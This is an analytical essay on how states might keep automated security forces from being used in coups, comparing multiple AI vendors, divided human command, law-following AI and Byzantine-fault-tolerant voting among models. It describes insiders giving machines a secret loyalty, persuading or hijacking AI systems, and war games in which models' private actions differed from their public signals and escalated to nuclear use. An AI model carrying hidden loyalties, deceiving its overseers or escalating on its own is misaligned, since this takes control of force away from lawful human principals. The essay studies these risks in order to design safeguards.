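Past human coups suggest that r matters more than s. The Forethought report cites cases from Erica De Bruin's book in which 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Those plotters had a tiny share of their armies and won because hardly anyone fought them.

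Buying from several developers limits s but does not by itself raise r. Training the machines to refuse unlawful orders does not raise r either, because a robot that refuses to join a coup and then stands still does nothing to stop it. To raise r, a state would need machines that actively fight other state forces. The machines could judge for themselves which side was acting lawfully, but Davidson and his co-authors expect people to be reluctant to trust them with that judgement. Otherwise a human would have to give the order, and the plotters could arrest that person first.

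## Whether rival systems need rival human commanders

A president who lawfully commands every machine can give them all the same order, whoever built them. That gap suggests a wider argument, which is that different vendors cannot act as counterweights to a commander at all:

1. Human counterweights stop coups mainly because their members have reasons of their own to resist.
2. An AI system has no career, pay or fear of punishment. It follows its principal's orders or its training.
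3. If every vendor's system answers to the same commander, none of them has a reason to resist him.
4. So buying from different vendors does not check the commander unless the systems also have different principals.

The argument only concerns coups led by the commander, not plots inside a developer.

### What machines lack

In De Bruin's case studies of human counterweights, soldiers with reasons to oppose a coup did more to defeat it than the difficulty of coordinating across forces did. Even if she overstated this, that difficulty would not hinder a president with automated forces, because he could send each vendor's machines an order through the usual channel without first checking who would support him.

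Human officials also risk prosecution, because US law makes it a crime for officials to abuse their authority by wilfully depriving people of constitutional rights (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, *Law-Following AI*, 2025).

Such a law would not deter a machine whose only aim was to carry out its principal's intentions. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) notes that such a system would lack incentives such as fear of prison, concern for its reputation, dislike of litigation and personal morality. More than forty scholars attended the workshop, and few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than human officials. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe is director of research, hosted the workshop, so the attendees were probably more sympathetic to this view than lawyers in general, though the threat of prison seems unlikely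 to deter a program in any case.

O'Keefe and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner's sight is permanently damaged, but he can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The federal statute allows suits only against a "person", the AI had deceived the medical staff, and in the example the state is immune.

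Under the second half of the premise, a system follows its principal's orders or its training, so training might make up for the motives it lacks. Even a guard with something to lose gives up once it is sure enough that a coup will succeed, but a developer could in principle train a system to refuse whatever the odds. For this to work, the system would have to be able to tell which orders to refuse.

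### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and his co-authors propose that governments should use only "law-following" AI agents, which are loyal to their principals within the limits of the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever the expected benefit to its principal outweighed the expected harm.

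Earlier writers on this subject mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about statutes with some reliability. They propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents and bar agents from certain government roles until they are shown to follow the law rigorously. The state could also deploy agents that refuse to work with any agent not verified as law-following. In a force with several vendors, vendor B's drones might then refuse to work with vendor A's.

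The proposal extends an old principle from the law of agency, which, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, assumes that someone acting for another person keeps an independent duty to obey the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan say in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that governments should verify that AI agents will obey the law "even when instructed not to".

Supporters of requiring AI systems to follow the law prefer law to a developer's own ethical rules because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about its meaning. But a coup may be over before a court rules. Suppose the president of the example country disputes the election result and declares an emergency. His attorney general issues an opinion that the decree is valid, and the speaker of parliament says it is not. The supreme court has not yet heard the case when the riot-control robots receive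 an order to clear the square.

The robots could use their own judgment. O'Keefe et al. worry that an AI reasoning from first principles might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and destabilise the legal order by acting on them. Forethought's report adds that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade the robots to support a coup.

Alternatively, the robots could predict how a court would rule. This ties them to a human authority, but some rules that bind the executive are unlikely ever to come before a court. The robots would also have to ignore certain predictions, such as that the president will pardon everyone involved. If they deferred completely to a court, the court could use them to stage a coup. Today, as Davidson and his co-authors point out, the army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed executive and legislative power. They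 suggest that AI systems could instead predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, but concede that this is less well defined.

A third option is to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the robots' instructions, which would give that author far too much power.

O'Keefe and his co-authors also ask whether a law-following requirement would conflict with the US president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If the systems had to accept his interpretation, the requirement would do little to restrain him. They worry that a single district judge might be able to change the behaviour of every law-following system in the country, and suggest giving such disputes to a randomly chosen panel of judges.

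Many areas of law depend on concepts such as intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) says cannot be applied straightforwardly to AI systems. Some useful steps towards a coup may also be legal. Davidson described to Filan how a head of state can fill the courts and legislature with loyalists and change the law in his own favour. He gave the example of Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. After such changes, a law-following robot might find nothing unlawful in the head of state's orders.

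Law-following AI therefore seems most useful against flagrant orders, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, and less useful against a patient president with good lawyers. Forethought mainly recommends putting a very large effort into finding ambiguous cases in advance and testing systems against them. That would probably help, although a plotter could look for cases the testers missed.

### Do more vendors make refusal more likely?

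Law-following training would weaken the third premise, because it would give the machines a reason to resist their commander. But a single vendor could provide that training. Whether extra vendors help depends on how many of them the commander needs.

As a made-up example, suppose each vendor's robots have a 90% chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the other vendors' robots.

| Arrangement | Chance that the president gets enough robots to obey |
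|---|---|
| One vendor | 10% |
| Three vendors, and he needs only one vendor's robots | about 27% |
| Three vendors, and he needs all of them | 0.1% |

Adding vendors hinders a president who needs the whole force, but it helps one who needs only a few hundred robots for one night, because he can try each vendor's robots in turn. He could also use exercises to find out which vendor's model refuses least often, then buy more of it. The middle row assumes that the robots that refuse do not fight those that obey.

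### Vendors as a second principal

Companies can also keep a say in how the state uses their systems. If a contract forbids using a vendor's robots against domestic protesters, and the vendor can enforce the ban, the vendor becomes a kind of second principal.

This seems to answer the argument directly. The machines may have no reason to resist, but the people who run the company do, since they have careers and can go to prison. With three vendors, the president would have to win over or coerce three sets of managers. Davidson and his co-authors favour contracts that let both sides veto particularly dangerous deployments. They argue that a leader may find it easier to drop the government's internal rules than a vendor's terms, which the government cannot alter by itself.

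One argument against giving vendors a strong veto over the machines is that it would weaken democratic accountability. An officer who refuses an unlawful order has taken an oath and answers to courts and elected officials, while a chief executive answers to a board and investors and might withhold the machines for commercial reasons during a lawful war. Company insiders are also among the people most likely to plot a coup, so the veto would give more power to people whom buying several systems was meant to restrain.

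Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), prompted by the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, develops the state's side of this objection. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of an AI-supported decision, including which model it uses, when the model refuses and who approves the final action. Suppliers can erode that control without bad intent. They may write restrictions into the model, change its behaviour in an update or threaten to withdraw service. They may know more than their customer about why the model refused a request, and military staff may gradually adapt their expectations to what the model will do.

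Wei and Shu propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts. The state would own the software that assigns tasks to models, applies restrictions and keeps records, and designated people or institutions would have to approve consequential actions. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiments. If the approvers all answered to the president, the design would remove the vendors' veto without adding another check on the president.

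Their test for military purchases is whether a mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy or withdraws. A force that passes is less vulnerable to any one company, but this also means that no single company can stop the president. Vendors could restrain him only if enough of them refused together, because he could move the work from any that refused to a more compliant supplier, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

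As a compromise, the legislature could write the limits and leave vendors only to enforce them. Voters could then change the rules, and the companies would have less discretion. Enforcement would still require a vendor to defy the government during a crisis. If the vendor had handed over a finished model and had no way to change it or cut it off, it could only sue.

### Dividing command among people

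The most direct solution is to give the machines more than one human commander. Forethought's report offers two designs based on the principle that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup.

In one arrangement, each officer commands a separate small group of weapons. A general can direct a large force only through these officers, as he does today. If the example country's 2,000 riot-control robots had twenty commanders with a hundred robots each, the president would need several of them to cooperate before he could clear the square. Any commander could refuse and order his robots to protect parliament.

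This design restores the human choice that automation removed, along with its weaknesses. The twenty commanders would watch one another and try to guess who was winning, as soldiers do in Singh's account of coups. It would also be easier to choose them for their loyalty, because there would be far fewer of them than the few thousand police officers they replaced. The design would offer very little protection if the president could dismiss a commander and reassign his robots in an afternoon.

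In the other design, a large group of weapons can act as one force, but orders to it take effect only after several people approve them. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. This would preserve more of the military advantage of coordinated machines.

Requiring more approvals makes a coup harder to launch but a lawful defence easier to block, a trade-off the report does not work through. With five approvers, a plotter can launch a coup by winning over the required number, or stop the lawful government from ordering a defence by arresting enough approvers to leave it short of that same number.

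| Approvals required, out of five | People a plotter must win over to use the force | People he must arrest to stop others using it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring everyone's approval makes a coup hardest to order, but it lets a plotter with forces elsewhere paralyse these weapons by arresting one person. Requiring three approvals out of five looks like a reasonable balance. A state could require fewer approvals for defensive orders, but most plotters would claim to be defending the constitution.

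A court with only a veto could not order the machines to seize power, so it would be less dangerous than a court whose interpretation they had to follow. But if orders went ahead unless the court objected, plotters could prevent a veto by locking the judges out of the building. If orders needed the court's consent, locking the judges out would stop the force from acting, which might suit plotters who had troops of their own. The veto would also be little help against a president who had already packed the court.

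### Three vendors or three commands

Two versions of the example country show what each kind of division contributes. In the first, three vendors with separate developers each supply a third of the automated forces, and the president commands them all. In the second, one vendor supplies all the machines, which are divided equally among three commands. The president commands the army, parliament appoints the head of a guard that protects parliament and the courts, and the elected mayor of the capital commands its police. In both versions, the machines follow any order from their own commander.

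| Who attempts the coup | Three vendors under one president | One vendor under three independent commands |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Nothing stops him | The other two commanders can order their machines to resist |
| A general | He fails unless he captures the president or the president's credentials | Any commander he has not captured can resist |
| An insider at a developer | The president can order the other two-thirds of the force to resist | Nothing stops him, because all the machines carry the same secret loyalty |
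| A hacker | The attack may reach only one vendor's machines | One flaw may expose every command |

The first country does better against a developer's insider than the earlier discussion of resistance might suggest, because the president has a strong motive to fight back and commands the rest of the force. But this defence depends on one person, and if the insider's machines reach the president first, the other two vendors' robots may be left without orders.

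The second country meets the requirement in the argument about principals, because the mayor and the head of the guard would probably lose their positions if the president seized power. That gives them much the same reason to resist that De Bruin's soldiers had. But either could join the president instead, and the two of them would then control two-thirds of the force. The mayor and the head of the guard would also have to be independent of the president in practice, with separate rules for appointment and dismissal and separate control of credentials. US state governors ordinarily command their National Guard units, but their control is not fully independent because the president can call those units into federal service.

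The argument for rival commanders holds for machines that simply obey, though law-following training or enforceable contracts could weaken it somewhat. Using several vendors protects against different people than using several commands does, so a state worried about both groups would need to divide its forces both ways.

Dividing the forces among several commands and vendors still leaves a gap if a commander and a developer's insider plot together. Suppose there are three commands, one of them under the president, and each uses the same three vendors equally. The president has a third of the forces and the insider controls a third of the machines in the other two commands, so together they control five-ninths, or about 56%. If each command used a single vendor instead, a president allied with the insider behind another command's machines would control two-thirds. With four commands that each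 used four vendors equally, their share would fall to seven-sixteenths, or about 44%. The remaining forces could then outmatch them, but only if more than three-quarters of those forces resisted.

Independent commands can also fight one another over matters unrelated to a coup, and De Bruin's concern that counterbalancing can lead to civil war applies to them too.

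## When parallel forces turn on the regime or on each other

Independent forces can stop a coup because they are able to fight, and they can use that ability for other purposes. A counterweight may attempt a coup itself, or mutiny to win concessions. It may resist someone else's coup but be too weak to end it, turning the coup into a civil war. Two forces may also fight over rank, money or a plan to merge them.

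A precaution against one of these failures can make another worse. For example, staffing a guard with loyalists makes a mutiny less likely, but loyalists are more likely to keep fighting once someone else has started a coup.

### Do counterweights turn coups into civil wars?

About a quarter of civil wars begin when a state's security forces split after a failed coup, according to *How Coups Escalate to Civil War* (De Bruin, 2016). De Bruin argued that a coup is most likely to escalate where several independent forces are stationed near the centres of political power, which is where Quinlivan thinks a parallel military should be. To test this, she set out to record how many security forces each country had between 1960 and 2010, whom they reported to, and how they recruited, trained and equipped their members.

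According to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin's later book finds that coup attempts are not particularly likely to bring about civil war, but that an armed counterweight raises the risk. This is compatible with the earlier figure of a quarter, which is a share of civil wars, not of coups.

*Will there be blood?* (De Bruin, 2019), published the year before her book, uses data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Just under half of the attempts involved deaths. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Coups against rulers who counterbalanced were no more violent than other coups, although in 2016 De Bruin had expected to find a link between the number of security forces and the violence of coups.

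Both results could be true, since a counterweight might leave the typical coup about as bloody as before while making a rare disaster somewhat more common. But countries with counterweights may have been at greater risk to begin with, a problem that also affects her finding on coup attempts. The escalation finding therefore seems less secure than her finding that counterbalancing makes coups fail.

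### The Dominican Republic, Sudan and Wagner

De Bruin's book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. In September 1963, officers overthrew the elected president, Juan Bosch, without bloodshed and installed a civilian junta. Young officers then rallied to Bosch's party, and in late 1964 they vowed to restore him, according to MIT's *Cascon Case DOM*. The junta never established its authority over competing conservative factions inside and outside the military, according to Country Studies' *Civil War and United States Intervention, 1965*.

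A second coup, on 24 and 25 April 1965, led to a civil war between Bosch's followers and units of the army and air force. EBSCO's *Civil War of the Dominican Republic* records that US troops left only after an election in 1966, which Bosch lost. Nobody had fought for him in 1963, but in 1965 both sides were armed. Part of the split was within the regular officer corps, though, so the case is better evidence that armed opposition makes coups escalate than that having separate forces does.

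Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF) grew out of the militias that rampaged across Darfur in the early 2000s. President Omar al-Bashir used the RSF against rebels and came to rely on it for protection against his own army. But in 2019 its commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo (known as Hemedti), joined the army's General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan in the coup that removed Bashir, as Brandon Bolte recounts. The two forces acted together again in October 2021, when they arrested the civilian prime minister.

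They then fell out over integrating the RSF into the army, as agreements on Sudan's political transition required. GIGA, a German research institute, puts this dispute at the core of the war. Dagalo stood to lose his independent command and perhaps the wealth that went with it. The RSF has extensive interests in gold, livestock, banking and construction, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline October-December 2025*.

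Fighting broke out in Khartoum on 15 April 2023. In *Sudan's Junta Chief Survived the Coup, but Can He Win the War?*, Matthews describes it as a failed coup by Burhan's former deputy that became a civil war. This does not really conflict with GIGA's account, because a force that fears absorption can save itself by seizing the government. As head of the army and chairman of the ruling council, Burhan formally commanded both forces, but this did not stop the RSF from fighting him.

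The war is now in its fourth year. The army retook Khartoum in 2025, and the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, that October. The army has since gained ground and is advancing towards Darfur. Senior RSF commanders have been changing sides almost every week under an amnesty, bringing hundreds of fighters with them, according to ABC News' *Tide shifts in Sudan's war as commanders defect from a notorious militia* (2026). The RSF is still advancing near the Ethiopian border, and Hendawi (2026), in *Sudan war grinds on with RSF seeking to stretch SAF's resources thin*, describes slow gains on both sides. The war has displaced some 13 million people and killed nearly 60,000, though aid groups warn that the true death toll could be much higher.

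A planned merger also preceded the Wagner mutiny in Russia. The Wagner Group, a private military company that fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries, operated far from Moscow and so was not a counterweight in the usual sense. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July, which would have ended the independence of Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin. He refused. On 24 June his men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, and a column set off for Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft on the way. That evening Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus, brokered a deal, and the column turned back. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

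Most Russian soldiers neither joined Wagner nor fought it. Their passivity let the column get close to Moscow, but it also meant there was little fighting to stop when the two sides began to bargain.

### What carries over to machines

A commander might resist the transfer of her drones to a rival, even though the drones cannot. In the version of the example country with three independent commands, suppose the president announces that the robots guarding parliament will pass to the army on 1 January. The head of the guard would lose her job and her protection against the president that day, so she would have a reason to act before then. She would need only a few operators, whereas Dagalo and Prigozhin had to persuade thousands of men to risk their lives.

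Prigozhin's quarrel was partly about a contract. A vendor about to lose its military business might have a similar motive, but it would also need hidden control over its machines. A state could make changes gradually, for example by transferring a tenth of the guard's robots each year, so that nobody lost everything at once. But a commander who opposed the transfer would then keep most of the robots for several years.

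Human soldiers often end a confrontation by giving up, because they do not want to kill their countrymen or be on the losing side. Machines that only obey orders would keep fighting until someone with authority stopped them, they ran out of power or ammunition, or the other side destroyed them. The RSF has been losing troops as individual commanders defect to save themselves, a motive robots would not have. A human commander could still change sides and use a single order to bring along every machine under their command. A war between automated forces might therefore continue after soldiers would have given up, and then end suddenly.

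Automation could also make such a war less deadly, because fewer soldiers would be fighting and the machines would not break a ceasefire out of revenge. But a commander who risks none of his own troops may be more willing to start a fight, and people living near parliament would still be in danger.

The speed of automated forces worries me less in a long war than in the first hour of a coup.

During its 2023 mutiny, Wagner's column spent most of a day on the road, which left time for a deal. Armed drones based in the capital could reach parliament minutes after an order, and a rival command whose machines were set to respond automatically would react just as quickly. Requiring a human decision before any response would leave time to find out whether the attack was real, but it would also give a real plotter a head start.

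### War games between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides some evidence about how models from different developers behave in a confrontation. In an experiment at King's College London, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

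On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both models chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident. Only some scenarios had a deadline.

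| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | How often it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 the other two times.

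GPT-5.2 was so restrained in open-ended games that its opponents learned to exploit it, but it became one of the more dangerous players as a deadline approached. In a scenario about the survival of a regime, it held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, when Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. A coup also has something like a deadline, since plotters usually need to win within hours. A security system that is restrained on ordinary patrols might therefore behave quite differently during one.

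The outcome also depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game. When Claude played itself in another scenario, each side found the other's threats highly credible, and the game ended in seven turns. Payne calls this a "credibility trap", in which belief in the other side's threats speeds up escalation. A state that fields several vendors' systems would therefore need to test them against one another as well as separately.

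Payne had found similar differences between developers' models before. In a 2025 study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which Payne summarises, models made nearly 32,000 decisions in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or exploit the other. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this was disastrous, and Anthropic's was more flexible.

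The war games are weak evidence about robots guarding a parliament. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to give statistical confidence in every finding, that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that newer models may behave differently. The rules also gave territory to whichever side escalated further, and enough territory won the game, so a model trying to win had good reason to escalate. The models played national leaders with fictional personalities, one of whom the instructions described as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures. A security robot would more likely have a narrow task and a human commander.

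### Deterrence against bloodshed

Supporters of dividing automated forces hope that a plotter who expects resistance will not attempt a coup. The best evidence against this is De Bruin's finding that human counterweights do not deter attempts. Payne's games are less relevant because they began with a crisis already under way, so they could not show whether a threat of resistance would have prevented it.

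How destructive a failed coup would be depends on how much of the force resists. A simple model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War gives a rough idea. Suppose all machines are equally good, any machine can fire at any enemy machine, and neither side gives up. If x and y are the numbers on each side, each side loses machines in proportion to the number of enemies still firing:

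dx/dt = −ky and dy/dt = −kx.

It follows that x² − y² stays constant, so if the side with x machines wins, √(x² − y²) of them survive. The table applies this to a plotter who controls 20 of a state's 100 machines.

| Share of the other 80 that resist | Machines resisting | Who wins | Machines destroyed on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | The plotter | About 10 |
| 25% | 20 | Nobody | 40 |
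| 50% | 40 | The resisters | About 25 |
| 100% | 80 | The resisters | About 23 |

Resistance is most destructive when it only just matches the plotter, at the threshold given by the earlier formula for r. A state that wants to avoid civil war should therefore aim well above that threshold. Overwhelming resistance should also deter better, provided plotters know about it in advance. Lanchester's assumptions are crude, but one of them, that neither side gives up, is probably closer to the truth for obedient machines than for soldiers.

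Even so, counterweights might prevent coups while causing some additional civil wars. In the earlier example, a ruler without counterweights faces a 10% yearly chance of a coup attempt, and 40% of attempts succeed. Suppose that 2% of attempts become civil wars. With counterweights, suppose the chance of an attempt rises to 12%, but only 20% succeed and 5% become civil wars. The yearly chance of a successful coup then falls from 4% to 2.4%, while the chance of a civil war rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, so the country avoids, on average, four successful coups for every additional civil war.

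These figures are invented, and whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what follows a successful coup. Many coups kill nobody, and a war like Sudan's is far worse than four such coups. But a ruler who seized power with automated forces would need less cooperation from soldiers and police afterwards, and might be much harder to remove. The case for accepting some risk of war is therefore stronger for automated forces than for human ones, but it rests on a prediction about such rulers that nobody has been able to test.

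## Dividing functions among systems or requiring them to agree

Automated forces can fight each other only if each can act without the others' consent. A state that feared civil war could still buy from several vendors but adopt an agreement rule, under which no machine could use force until, for example, two of three vendors' AI systems had approved the action. Most of the examples so far have instead used a partition, in which each AI system has sole control of its own share of the forces or their functions.

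Dividing functions among systems limits what a subverted system controls, but that system can still use its share without anyone's approval. Requiring the systems to agree stops it from acting alone, but may let one subverted or broken system block all the others.

### Ways to partition

The simplest way to divide functions is to give each existing force its own vendor. In the example country, vendor A could supply the army's drones, vendor B the police robots and vendor C the presidential guard's machines. Few of the systems would need to work together. But the vendors' shares would not be equally dangerous. The guard might have the fewest machines, yet they would be closest to the president, and coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader.

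Dividing territory among vendors has a similar problem. One vendor per region would work for border towers, but the vendor covering the capital would matter far more than the rest. The state could split the capital between two vendors, but their machines would then have to share its streets.

A state could also divide the work by function. One system would process the sensor data, another would propose targets, another would send commands to the machines, and another would audit the records. No single system would have everything it needed for a normal operation, but the command system could probably move machines without the others. A subverted sensing system could not move machines, but it could falsely report that a crowd outside parliament had rifles, and uncompromised targeting and command systems might then respond as if to a real attack. The sensing, targeting or command system could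 also halt the whole operation by doing nothing. The audit system is the safest to hand to an outside vendor, because a plotter who subverted it could hide activity but would not gain control of any weapons.

Wei and Shu's design also divides functions, by placing state-owned software between vendors' models and any consequential action. Vendors cannot act alone, but whoever controls the state's software can. Wei and Shu write that a system that stops when a model becomes unavailable may be safer than one that continues unchecked, but that it is "strategically brittle" without a replacement.

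### The numbers for three systems

If each of three AI systems independently has a 5% chance of being controlled by a plotter, the chance that at least one is controlled is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. The chance that at least two are is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or 0.73%. The chance that all three are is 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

| Arrangement | Chance of a hijacked action | What the hijacker can use | Chance of a blocked action |
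|---|---|---|---|
| One system runs everything | 5% | The whole force | 5% |
| Partition into thirds | 14.3% | At least a third of the force | 14.3%, but only in the subverted share |
| Two of three must agree | 0.73% | The whole force | 0.73% |
| All three must agree | 0.0125% | The whole force | 14.3% |

Requiring two of three systems to agree is better in both respects than relying on one system. Dividing the force among three systems makes it more likely that a plotter controls part of it, but he usually controls only a third, and the rest can defeat him if more than half of it resists.

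The hijacking figures for the agreement rules are probably too high in one respect, because two subverted systems will approve the same coup only if they serve the same plotter. If one is loyal to its developer's chief executive and another to a foreign state, they may both block lawful orders, though they are unlikely to cooperate. But the figures would be too low if one cause could subvert several systems together. NASA had a similar concern about the Space Shuttle, where four computers ran the same flight software. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System*, the risk of a software error affecting all four was one reason for considering a separate backup.

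Agreement also fails more abruptly than partition. Agreement protocols tolerate a stated number of corrupt machines, and Li and Mazières point out in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* that traditional protocols guarantee nothing once that number is exceeded. A plotter who controls two of three systems can send valid orders to the entire force under a two-of-three rule, whereas under a partition the remaining third of the force can still fight him.

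Requiring unanimity also blocks more legitimate requests by mistake. If each honest system wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests, independently of the others, a rule that requires all three to agree blocks 5.9% of them. A two-of-three rule blocks about 0.12%. Commanders would face wrongful refusals every week and might never see a coup, so they would press to drop the unanimity rule.

The Shuttle's first launch attempt, in April 1981, is a mild example of a safeguard blocking the whole system. About 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup software on the fifth computer. According to an account reproduced on NASA's website, it could not start while the primary software was already running on the other four, so the flight was delayed. A launch delay does little harm, but a similar delay in responding to an attack might do more.

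One remedy is to remove a faulty system from the vote. When one of the Shuttle's four primary computers failed, the voting group shrank to three, and two of those could identify a second failure, according to United Space Alliance (2007). A state could likewise remove a vendor's broken system. But a plotter who could declare uncompromised systems faulty might expel them until a system he controlled could decide alone. The number of approvals required should therefore stay the same when the group shrinks, even though this makes a blockage more likely.

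### Who counts the votes?

The simplest design uses a single program that receives the three answers and releases the order if at least two are yes. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose that several AI models, ideally from different vendors, should decide each critical action together. They allow either a dedicated vote-counter like this one or having the machines that run the models settle the result by exchanging messages.

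When a single counter tallies the votes, whoever corrupts it can report approvals that no system gave. If the counter also had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of a hijacked action under the two-of-three rule would rise from 0.73% to about 5.7%, which is worse than the 5% chance with one AI system and no vote.

Without the counter, the machines have to agree on a result among themselves, even though some of them may be corrupt. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presents this as a story about generals who must reach a common decision although some are traitors. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In a real system, the "commander" is whatever supplies an input, such as a radar or a headquarters computer, and the "lieutenants"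 are the machines that use it.

Three generals cannot solve the problem if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the commander tells lieutenant 1 to attack, but lieutenant 2 says that he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. If the commander is the traitor and did tell lieutenant 2 to retreat, lieutenant 2 has to retreat for the same reason, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

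With four generals, each lieutenant can tell the other two what he heard from the commander and then follow the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the two truthful reports outvote his. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. Lamport and colleagues showed that tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven.

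A state that applied this result directly would need four AI developers to tolerate one corrupt one. Under certain conditions, fewer are enough:

- **Signed messages.** If nobody can forge a signature, the lieutenants can show each other their signed orders, and a commander who signed two different ones exposes himself. Three generals can then cope with one traitor. The method depends on machines being able to tell when a message has failed to arrive, which requires a known maximum delay and closely synchronised clocks. A plotter who can slow the network could break that condition.
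- **A trusted component in each machine.** A tamper-resistant counter can number every message, so that a machine cannot send different versions under the same number. This reduces the requirement from 3f + 1 machines to 2f + 1, and the rounds of messages from three to two, according to *Scalable Byzantine Consensus via Hardware-assisted Secret Sharing* (2016). The design assumes that the component may crash but never cheat, so its manufacturer becomes another point of control.
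- **Separate machines for ordering and for work.** Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, use 3f + 1 machines only to agree on the sequence of requests. The expensive work of carrying out the requests needs just 2g + 1 machines to tolerate g faulty ones.

The last option suits a state with few developers to choose from. It could run four simple machines itself to put requests in order, and buy the AI systems that judge those requests from three developers. However, Yin and colleagues assume that all honest machines give the same answer to the same request, and AI models from different developers often would not.

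Each robot could also count the votes for itself. Yin and colleagues note that existing designs give each user of a service its own vote-counter to avoid a single point of failure. In a security force, a small device in each robot would unlock its weapon only after verifying two signatures on the same numbered order. A plotter who corrupted one device would then gain only one robot. The device should run a short, fixed program that outside experts can read in full, and it should not come from the company that supplies the robot's AI model. If the same company supplied both, a plotter there could remove the lock.

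If robots do nothing by default, a corrupt system has little influence when the two honest systems agree. If both approve an order, every robot has enough signatures to act, and if both refuse, no robot has more than one. When they disagree, the corrupt system can supply the second approval to all of the robots or only some of them. Lamport and colleagues did not consider such cases a problem, because neither choice can be called bad if loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That reasoning is less reassuring in a constitutional crisis, because honest systems are most likely to disagree when an order's legality is in dispute, and a plotter can choose to act at such a moment.

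The vote also depends on the accuracy of the systems' input. An agreement protocol can ensure that they all use the same input, but not that the input is true. If all three rely on one camera feed, whoever controls that feed can cause them to approve the same mistake, even if each system works correctly. The systems therefore need separate sensors as well as separate models.

### Why the models should not negotiate

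Experiments with small models suggest that language models told to discuss an order until they agree would often deadlock. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 copies of a model to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50. No copy had any reason to prefer one number to another. Even with no traitor present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 75.4% of these runs, but only 59.1% when its instructions warned that traitors might be present. Adding traitors mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to a wrong result.

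Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found a similar weakness and a simple way to reduce it. They used a still smaller model, with 15 honest agents and a varying number of traitors. A fixed program discarded the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw the rest. In one test with two traitors, the agents agreed in one run out of ten without the filter and in all ten with it. The traitors pushed towards extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that subtler traitors might evade it.

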